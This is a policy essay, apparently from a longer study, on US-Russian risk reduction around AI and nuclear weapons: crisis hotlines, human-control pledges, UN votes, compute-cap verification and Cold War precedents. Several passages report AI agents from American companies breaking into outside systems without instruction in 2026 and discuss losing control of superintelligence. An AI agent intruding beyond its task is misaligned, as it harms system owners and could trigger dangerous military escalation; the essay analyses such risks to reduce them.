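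The 1988 agreement did not require this warning, because the Oreshnik's range is too short to be covered. Moscow sent it anyway, during one of the worst periods in its relations with Washington, so American officers had an explanation for the launch when their sensors detected it. The channel worked, but it may not have prevented a disaster. The missile was flying towards Ukraine, not a NATO country, so the officers might have stayed calm without the warning.

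A launch notification helps only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a rocket rising off Norway and feared that it was an American submarine-launched missile. President Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. An AI early-warning program would have the same problem if nobody entered the notice into its data.

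### When the recipient does not believe the message

Leaders can lie to each other even over a hotline that works. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested to Leonid Brezhnev over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president. The exchange gave Carter another reason to distrust Moscow. He told a television interviewer that Brezhnev's explanation was obviously false, and that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet aims more than anything else during his time in office.

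President Johnson had more success on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. Soviet ships in the area could have tracked the aircraft, so Johnson would have gained little by lying. His message also arrived while the aircraft's purpose was still in question, whereas Brezhnev was justifying an invasion that had already happened.

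In October 2022 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned several Western counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim. Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites. Eleven days after the calls, they reported that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Because inspectors could test Shoigu's claim, Western governments did not have to rely on his word.

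These cases suggest that a hotline message reduces disbelief only if the recipient can check it. In the earlier example, AI agents from an American company are inside a Russian research institute. During a crisis, Russian analysts initially see a 60% chance that American intelligence is responsible. The table shows how different American replies would change that figure. All the probabilities are invented.

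| American reply | Chance that an innocent government could give it | Chance that a guilty one could | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple denial | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| Denial with the agents' logs, which Russia can compare with its own records | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Company's public admission, with access for outside investigators | 60% | 5% | 11% |

A denial is barely persuasive, even if the hotline delivers it in minutes, because a guilty government would issue one too. The company's admission would be far more persuasive, but it might take weeks to arrange, and the hotline would do little to shorten that delay.

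Washington could also offer to have the company shut down its agents at an agreed minute, so that Russian officers could see the intrusion stop. This would prove that Americans controlled the agents, but it would not rule out that an official had ordered the intrusion, and a suspicious general might take it as a confession. The shutdown would still end the intrusion, which might matter more to him than who was responsible.

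Even if a message is not believed, a leader who wants to wait can still cite it as a reason to do so. But an attacking government would gain the most from such a delay, and officers who wanted to strike back would point this out. A channel is therefore most useful early in a crisis, before either side fears that it could lose its missiles by waiting an hour.

### An AI incident channel with Moscow

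After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The case for a similar channel with Moscow is based on incidents in the summer of 2026, when American companies' AI agents broke into outside systems without being told to. Such an accident is more dangerous in Russia because Russia, unlike China, keeps missiles ready to launch on warning.

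The bargain would be less equal than the one with China. Chinese and American companies both run advanced agents, so each government can expect to need explanations from the other. Russia has few frontier systems that could escape into American networks, although Russian hackers could lose control of agents built on foreign models. Washington would mostly be answering Moscow's questions, and some Americans would object to telling a hostile government about American companies' failures.

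The two governments could ask each other about intrusions by AI agents without a new treaty, because the 2013 arrangement already lets the risk reduction centres carry questions about serious cyber incidents. They could agree on a standard form giving the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses involved, and whether the sender thought a company or a government agency was running the agents.

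Finding out what had happened would be the slowest step. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents, and a hotline could not have conveyed that answer sooner. A question from the victim might have sped up the search. If Russian officers sent a list of suspicious addresses on the third day of an attack, American officials could ask the main AI companies that afternoon whether any of the addresses were theirs. The companies would need to keep good records and have someone on duty to answer.

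The cyber channel's one well-documented use in a dispute came on 31 October 2016, a week before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering. According to NBC News, the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. American officials described the Russian reply as noncommittal. They found no sign that Russian hackers changed vote counts on election day, but WikiLeaks went on publishing emails that Russian intelligence had stolen. It is unknown whether the warning prevented worse interference.

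Moscow might also use an AI channel to accuse Washington of directing Ukraine's cyberattacks, and any unanswered accusation could become propaganda. Moscow made a public issue of Denmark's silence in July 2026. Washington could reduce this risk by promising to acknowledge every inquiry without promising to share everything it found. A classified military AI agent would be the hardest case, because American officials would probably refuse to confirm that it existed. Even so, the channel would cost very little and could settle the most likely kind of accident, in which a company has made a mistake and has no government secret to protect.

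### Promises to keep humans in control

In a July 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, by GZERO Media, State Department official Paul Dean later invited China and Russia to make the same commitment.

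China has made part of the promise that the three Western powers made. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Their statement covers only the decision, while the Western promise also covers the information that leads to it, and so would apply to early warning and to the advice a president receives. Neither promise bans AI from those tasks, and an officer who approved every alarm the software raised would arguably still be "involved".

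By June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control, according to SIPRI. In October 2026, an Indian delegate told the UN that India supports the principle that humans should make the decision, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* in News India Times.

Russia has not made a comparable pledge about AI. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, which implies that a human makes it, but does not specify what software may do before or after he decides. Kommersant reports that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, appealed to the five main nuclear powers in June 2023 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. No serious discussion followed, which Kommersant attributes to the confrontation over Ukraine and to Western attempts to hold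 back Russian and Chinese technology.

Russian leaders, including Putin, support human control of AI in principle, but Moscow objects to binding its nuclear forces through a text written largely by countries without nuclear weapons.

### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico introduced the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications in 2025. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico said it created no new body and cost nothing.

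The United States and Russia voted against the resolution in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full General Assembly. They also opposed a broader resolution on military AI.

| Resolution and vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
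| Military AI in general, General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The committee probably voted on the nuclear text on 31 October, because the American, British and French explanation "after the vote" has that date. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 6 November. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents in committee as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

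No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution in the Assembly. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, six voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France jointly objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their promise of human control. The objection has some merit, because the resolution mentions that AI might help to verify disarmament but not that it might catch a false alarm. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland and Australia had similar reservations but voted in favour, which suggests that the omission was not reason enough to oppose the resolution.

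The American delegation objected more strongly to the broader resolution, which mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The delegation had supported the resolution in 2024 but now said the text risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over AI.

Russia gave different reasons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate called the nuclear resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control. He also said that separating the subject from the wider nuclear balance was counterproductive, and that discussion should be mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

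Definitions matter because "AI" could mean a program that removes noise from a radar signal or a language model that advises a president, and a sensible rule would treat them differently. But the United States and China affirmed human control without defining "AI" or "human control", and they later set up an incident channel without agreeing on what to call the technology. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear powers is less convincing because Sullivan's appeal did not lead to any.

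The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. It is unclear whether the committee voted on a new text that autumn, and there is little sign that either government has changed its position. In November, 72news, a Russian regional outlet, reported that Russia's UN ambassador saw no reason for further limits on military AI and that UN discussion of rules for AI weapons had been put off until 2028. Russia has been more open to talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. In Vorontsov (2025), *Statement by Russia*, a Foreign Ministry official praised that forum's work on weapons that use AI.

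### Could anyone check such a promise?

Inspectors could verify earlier nuclear agreements because they had something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept as conclusive.

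Even a perfect method of examining software would leave inspectors with practical problems. They would need access to a country's most secret computers, and each government would fear that a visit might show its rival how to disable them. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the program they examined was the one in use. Even then, a technician could install different software an hour after the inspectors left, whereas a missile takes months to build.

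Human control also depends on whether people check an AI system's alerts before confirming them. If a duty officer confirmed all 200 alerts that a system raised during a year of exercises, the log would look the same whether he had checked each one or pressed the button out of habit. A foreign inspector might learn more by planting false alerts and counting how many the officer rejected, but no nuclear power is likely to allow that.

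Compliance could also depend on hidden details. Russia's Perimeter system may be compatible with a promise of human control if officers make the final decision to launch, but not if it fires automatically. Outsiders could not tell from a promise by Moscow which is the case.

A promise that nobody can check may still affect the government that makes it. An officer who thinks a new system gives software too much authority can cite the promise to his superiors. An American officer can also cite the defence act for 2025, in which Congress wrote that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russian officers have less freedom to object and no independent legislature to support them, so the same promise would probably restrain Moscow less.

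Promises can also give governments something specific to discuss. The three Western powers could explain what they mean by "informing" a decision, for example whether an officer must see the raw radar data or only the software's summary. Russia could explain what it thinks human control requires, since it says the lack of a definition is the obstacle. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures of this kind, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Each side could say how many people must confirm an alarm, and whether they use independent sensors, without revealing its code.

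A government might relax its guard because of a promise its rival is not keeping. It can limit that danger by making no change to its own forces that depends on the rival keeping the promise. Washington would lose nothing if Moscow pledged human control and then broke its word, provided American planners had never counted on a Russian officer to stop a false alarm.

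## Agreements to limit or share advanced AI

Hotlines and promises about nuclear launches do not reduce the American lead in AI. Other proposals address the lead itself, because a government that did not fear its rival's AI would have little reason to attack. Governments could limit the most dangerous AI development, share the benefits or control of advanced AI, or let one country win the AI race quickly and reassure the others afterwards.

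Supporters of limits think that nobody should build a superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, and that rivals will hold back only if each can verify that the others are doing the same. Their plans usually cap the computing power used to train a single model and don't restrict smaller models.

Supporters of sharing advanced AI want to give other countries a stake in the leading country's success. Those countries might get access to that country's models and chips, or a vote in an international body that runs the most capable systems.

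Some people think a race is unavoidable and want the United States to win it quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that Washington could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

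### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions made by supporters of racing are true. These are that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption.

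A rival that shared those assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Better security might keep spies from copying the research and ending the US lead, but a desperate rival would then have no option left except force.

If the project survives, its owner could still lose control of the system, and a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up. That speed would leave engineers very little time to test their controls.

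Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give the few people who command it the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over rival countries. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so an American victory in the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

A race might not cause a war if rivals did not grasp the stakes, if the United States could hide its project, or if rivals thought they could win. Russia has no realistic chance of winning, so it would stay calm only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or was counting on China to win.

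People often describe a race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still keep both states from racing.

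That result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, as the table shows.

| Value of racing alone and winning | Hold back if the chance that the rival does too is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.8 | 83% |
| 12 | Never |

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about the value of winning the race to superintelligence. He thinks a careful winner could make superintelligence safe. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup. No evidence settles the question, and a president who sided with Aschenbrenner would want much stronger proof of Chinese restraint before signing an agreement.

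The model fits the United States and China better than Russia. Russia has no superintelligence project to give up, so it must choose between accepting the American lead, stealing from American projects and attacking them. A deal between the United States and China could reduce Russia's reasons to attack.

The model also treats racing as a government decision. But American companies are building more capable AI for profit, so a president who decided not to race would still have to stop them.

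### What a fast victory would mean for others

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if the United States reached superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidated China into accepting its safety regime or disarmed China with tolerable losses. The US government would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

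An American victory in the AI competition would give the United States a decisive advantage over Russia only if Russia's nuclear arsenal could no longer retaliate. Russia would then depend on American goodwill, and nobody could enforce any reassurance the United States offered after that point. Russia would therefore have most reason to prevent the kind of victory that would let the United States dictate terms to it.

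The plan could still work if the decisive step came too quickly for any rival to respond. But the United States would be relying on surprise against Russia, which keeps missiles ready to launch on warning.

### Sharing safety research

Besides defeat and war, Rendall and colleagues worry that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, because countries racing to build it divert time and money from safety research. They think China is not yet racing, but that American talk of a race could make it start. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

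Some researchers doubt that governments could verify strict limits on advanced AI or would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They would rather steer research towards defensive uses and share methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. As a precedent for sharing, they cite the American decision to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

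Washington would give up little by following this advice, and it could prevent an accident that harmed everyone, including Russia. It would do much less to reduce Russian fear of American power. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed the US president would not reassure Russia's General Staff, and methods that make AI more obedient also make it more useful as a weapon.

### The case against arms control for AI

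Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute long sceptical of arms control.

Some critics call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. Under a missile treaty, inspectors count missiles and compare the total with a ceiling. But the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and no inventory would record the difference. In their view, countries are really competing over the chips, factories, engineers and electricity that go into AI.

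They also expect cheating, arguing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and describe Soviet and Russian compliance with arms control as extremely poor. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny chips, cloud computing, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

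According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the part containing the count-and-cap argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.

The difficulty of verification is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, because an inspector cannot tell a harmless chatbot from a hacker's assistant by looking at the computer. It is a weaker objection to a cap on training, since an inspector would only need to know how much computing went into a model. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on knowing where chips are. An exporter that loses track of its chips cannot keep them out of Russia, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that some chips get past today's controls. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

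Unlike a treaty, export controls don't need Moscow's consent, but they widen the gap in AI between the US and Russia, which might frighten Moscow. Dodge and Hochberg accept that states will risk war over interests they value highly enough, but do not discuss whether access to AI could become such an interest.

### What inspectors could count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban AI training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴, a one followed by 24 zeros. Another sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

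The table shows how quickly different owners could reach each limit. The calculations use an assumed average of 400 trillion operations a second per H100 chip and the earlier estimates of 2.12 million H100-equivalents at the two largest American sites and 1,500 in Russia's four listed supercomputers.

| Limit on one training run | Two largest American sites | Russia's four listed supercomputers |
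|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 20 minutes | 19 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 hours | 6 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2 weeks | 53 years |

Under the loosest limit, inspectors could almost ignore Russia's known machines. Under the strictest, they would have to watch them closely.

New chips are the easiest thing to count because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty body could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Russia has no factory that could supply a secret programme with comparable chips.

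Older chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, their combined capacity would be more than 600 times Russia's listed capacity.

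Inspectors could also look for buildings and electricity use. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. One with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with smaller data centres having less distinctive cooling equipment.

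The Russian supercomputer Chervonenkis draws less than 0.6 megawatts, so satellites might never identify it if it were moved to a warehouse. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on a search for secret data centres.

### What inspectors could examine

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking the work that an owner declares and checking for undeclared work. It describes six largely independent methods, three of which depend on equipment and three on people.

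To let inspectors check a declared training run, a company could save a copy of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. If the company had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would expose the fraud about 95% of the time. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the whole site had done, and if the declared work accounted for only two-thirds of it, inspectors would ask about the rest.

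Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, suspicious purchases | In use; effectiveness unclear |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Used under other agreements; depends on people's honesty and safety |
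| Tracking every new chip | Who owns new chips and where they are | Proposed; today's few suppliers make it feasible |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether a cluster did only its declared work | Proposed |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether declared work accounts for all activity | Proposed; technical problems unsolved |

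Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident in a system for verifying compliance with AI agreements. They also say that a party trying to cheat could probably get around the verification equipment until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

An agreement might also have to cover research, because a better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, in both secret projects and declared laboratories. A government can hide a small group of mathematicians more easily than a data centre. Very capable AI could help a party to the agreement cheat, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very hard to build checks that would withstand it.

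### What a government could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government that tried hard might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. With 100,000 chips, the owner could exceed even a limit of 10²⁷ operations in under ten months, though with 10,000 it would need about eight years.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could work underwater, but that its construction would be hard to conceal. A data center built in violation of a treaty is more likely to be hidden in an old mine or an ordinary industrial building, where trucks delivering equipment would attract no attention.

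Progress in algorithms will make it easier to hide the development of a dangerous model. If the computing needed halved every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and those would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Strict limits might therefore work for some years, and governments would have to use that time to find a more durable arrangement.

Koopmanschap and Barten set aside politics, which might defeat a treaty sooner than technology would. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often threatens the monitored state's security. A register of every AI chip would make this problem acute for Russia, because it would also be a list of targets. Yandex moved its supercomputers after October's drone strikes without saying where,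 and the Kremlin would be reluctant to give their locations to a government that shares intelligence with Ukraine.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has twice offered to share a technology that frightened Moscow. Bernard Baruch, an American financier and presidential adviser, presented the first offer to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and license the harmless uses. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

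Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether inspections or nuclear disarmament should come first, and neither order was safe for both sides. Bernard Baruch's American plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, while Andrei Gromyko's Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and on 25 December Soviet scientists started their first reactor. Days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes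 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto any further action in the Security Council.

A better plan might also have failed, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb. But any plan to put advanced AI under international control would raise the same dispute over who should go first. If Russia and China had to accept inspections while American companies kept their best models, they would be in the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

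Giving up advanced AI would be harder to verify than giving up nuclear weapons, because inspectors can watch engineers dismantle a bomb, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A joint authority would therefore have to control the chips that run the models. To reduce the risk of going first, both sides could place their chips under its supervision in small batches at the same time. Russia has few chips, so it would be asking for a vote in the authority while contributing very little.

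### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that it would let the United States strike first and then block their retaliation. Some analysts now fear that AI might do the same.

Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Reagan promised to share the defence system once it worked. He compared the system to the gas masks that countries kept after banning poison gas. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not share even oil-drilling equipment or milking machines. He wanted work on the system confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended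 without an agreement.

Reagan seems to have been sincere, but sincerity could not solve the commitment problem. The handover would have come years later, under another president, and Congress could have blocked it. The system did not exist, so he had nothing to hand over as proof.

An American offer to share superintelligence with Russia would meet the same objection. Washington does not let Nvidia sell Russia its advanced AI chips. Life.ru reports that the United States has adopted a new sanctions law, though the Kremlin says it does not know when or whether Washington will apply it. An offer would be more believable if it started by giving Russia something useful now. But few in Washington would agree to strengthen Russia while it is at war with Ukraine, and access to an American online service would not satisfy Putin, who fears that a foreign supplier could switch it off.

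Soon after sharing had failed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit. Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence in February 1987, and that December the two countries signed an agreement to destroy them all under inspection. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so a bargain can work even if one side gives up much more. But each side could watch the other destroy weapons that threatened it, whereas Russia has no AI that the United States would make large concessions to remove.

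### Russia's place in the new forums

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is the second attempt at such talks. According to Kommersant, the first attempt, under President Biden in 2024, ended after one meeting because the two sides wanted different agendas and disagreed about Taiwan.

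On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what the US government wanted from the next meeting, planned for Shenzhen later that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up their channel for AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as hoping to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". None of this would slow either country's AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

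Russia is not part of this dialogue but belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country joined, according to Kommersant. Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a Chinese attempt to write the rules and spread technology to China's friends. According to Vesti, Foreign Minister Lavrov told the broadcaster RBC that WAICO is open to everyone and contrasted it with Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips. He described Pax Silica as a closed club meant to stop its members from defecting to China. WAICO might help Russia get Chinese models, but it cannot limit American AI because the United States is not a member.

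Moscow says it would prefer talks that include everyone. In October, according to Prime, Deputy Foreign Minister Alimov listed Russia's aims as non-discriminatory access to technology, a smaller digital divide, and resistance to unilateral restrictions and "technological colonialism". He named the United Nations as the main forum. These demands suit a country that sanctions have cut off from chips. They concern access far more than safety, and they would require the United States to give up its export controls with no stated commitment from Russia in return.

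### Would a deal without Moscow reassure it?

The answer depends on what Washington and Beijing agreed to do.

| US-Chinese agreement | Likely effect on Russian fear of an American lead | Likely effect on Russian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts and shared testing methods | Very small | None |
| Verified cap on the largest training runs | Lower, if Russia believes the inspections | Fewer chips, unless Russia joins |
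| Joint control of superintelligence | Higher | Dependence on both countries |

A verified cap should reassure Russia most, because it would slow the only programmes that could plausibly threaten its deterrent. Russia would give up nothing in return. But the agreement could also damage Russian AI. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, members would normally refuse to send chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, so Russia could lose its Chinese suppliers through a treaty it had no part in writing.

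Russia would also lose the hope that China might catch up and balance the United States. In August Lavrov cited assessments he considered trustworthy that China is moving faster and more effectively in AI. If China stopped at a limit agreed with the United States, the American lead over Russia would remain, and Moscow would have to trust inspection reports from two countries that had chosen to exclude it.

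Russian officials know from their own history that an agreement between other powers can look suspicious to a country outside it. When the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the 1963 nuclear test ban, China denounced it as a fraud. Its suspicion was partly justified, since Kennedy had used the talks to sound out Khrushchev about the Chinese nuclear programme. The Kremlin could suspect Washington and Beijing of using AI talks to discuss Russia in the same way.

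Moscow has not condemned US-Chinese contacts in general. Peskov called them extremely important, though he was speaking about a trade truce. In November China's Foreign Ministry said it was in touch with Moscow and Washington about a possible three-way summit, according to a Sputnik headline that does not mention AI.

Washington and Beijing would have a practical reason to bring Russia into a real cap. A company could evade the limit by building its data centre in a country outside the agreement, and Russia has abundant power and plenty of empty land. Defence24 reports that Dmitriev is already seeking foreign partners for data centres there. Russia could offer to keep forbidden projects off its territory and accept inspections of large new sites in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips below the limit.

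The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Russia would probably dislike the comparison, because it puts a nuclear superpower in the position of a country that gives up the most powerful technology. Russia would also have to trust that the chip shipments would continue. But unlike Reagan's missile shield, the chips already exist, and Russia could allow inspections one shipment at a time.
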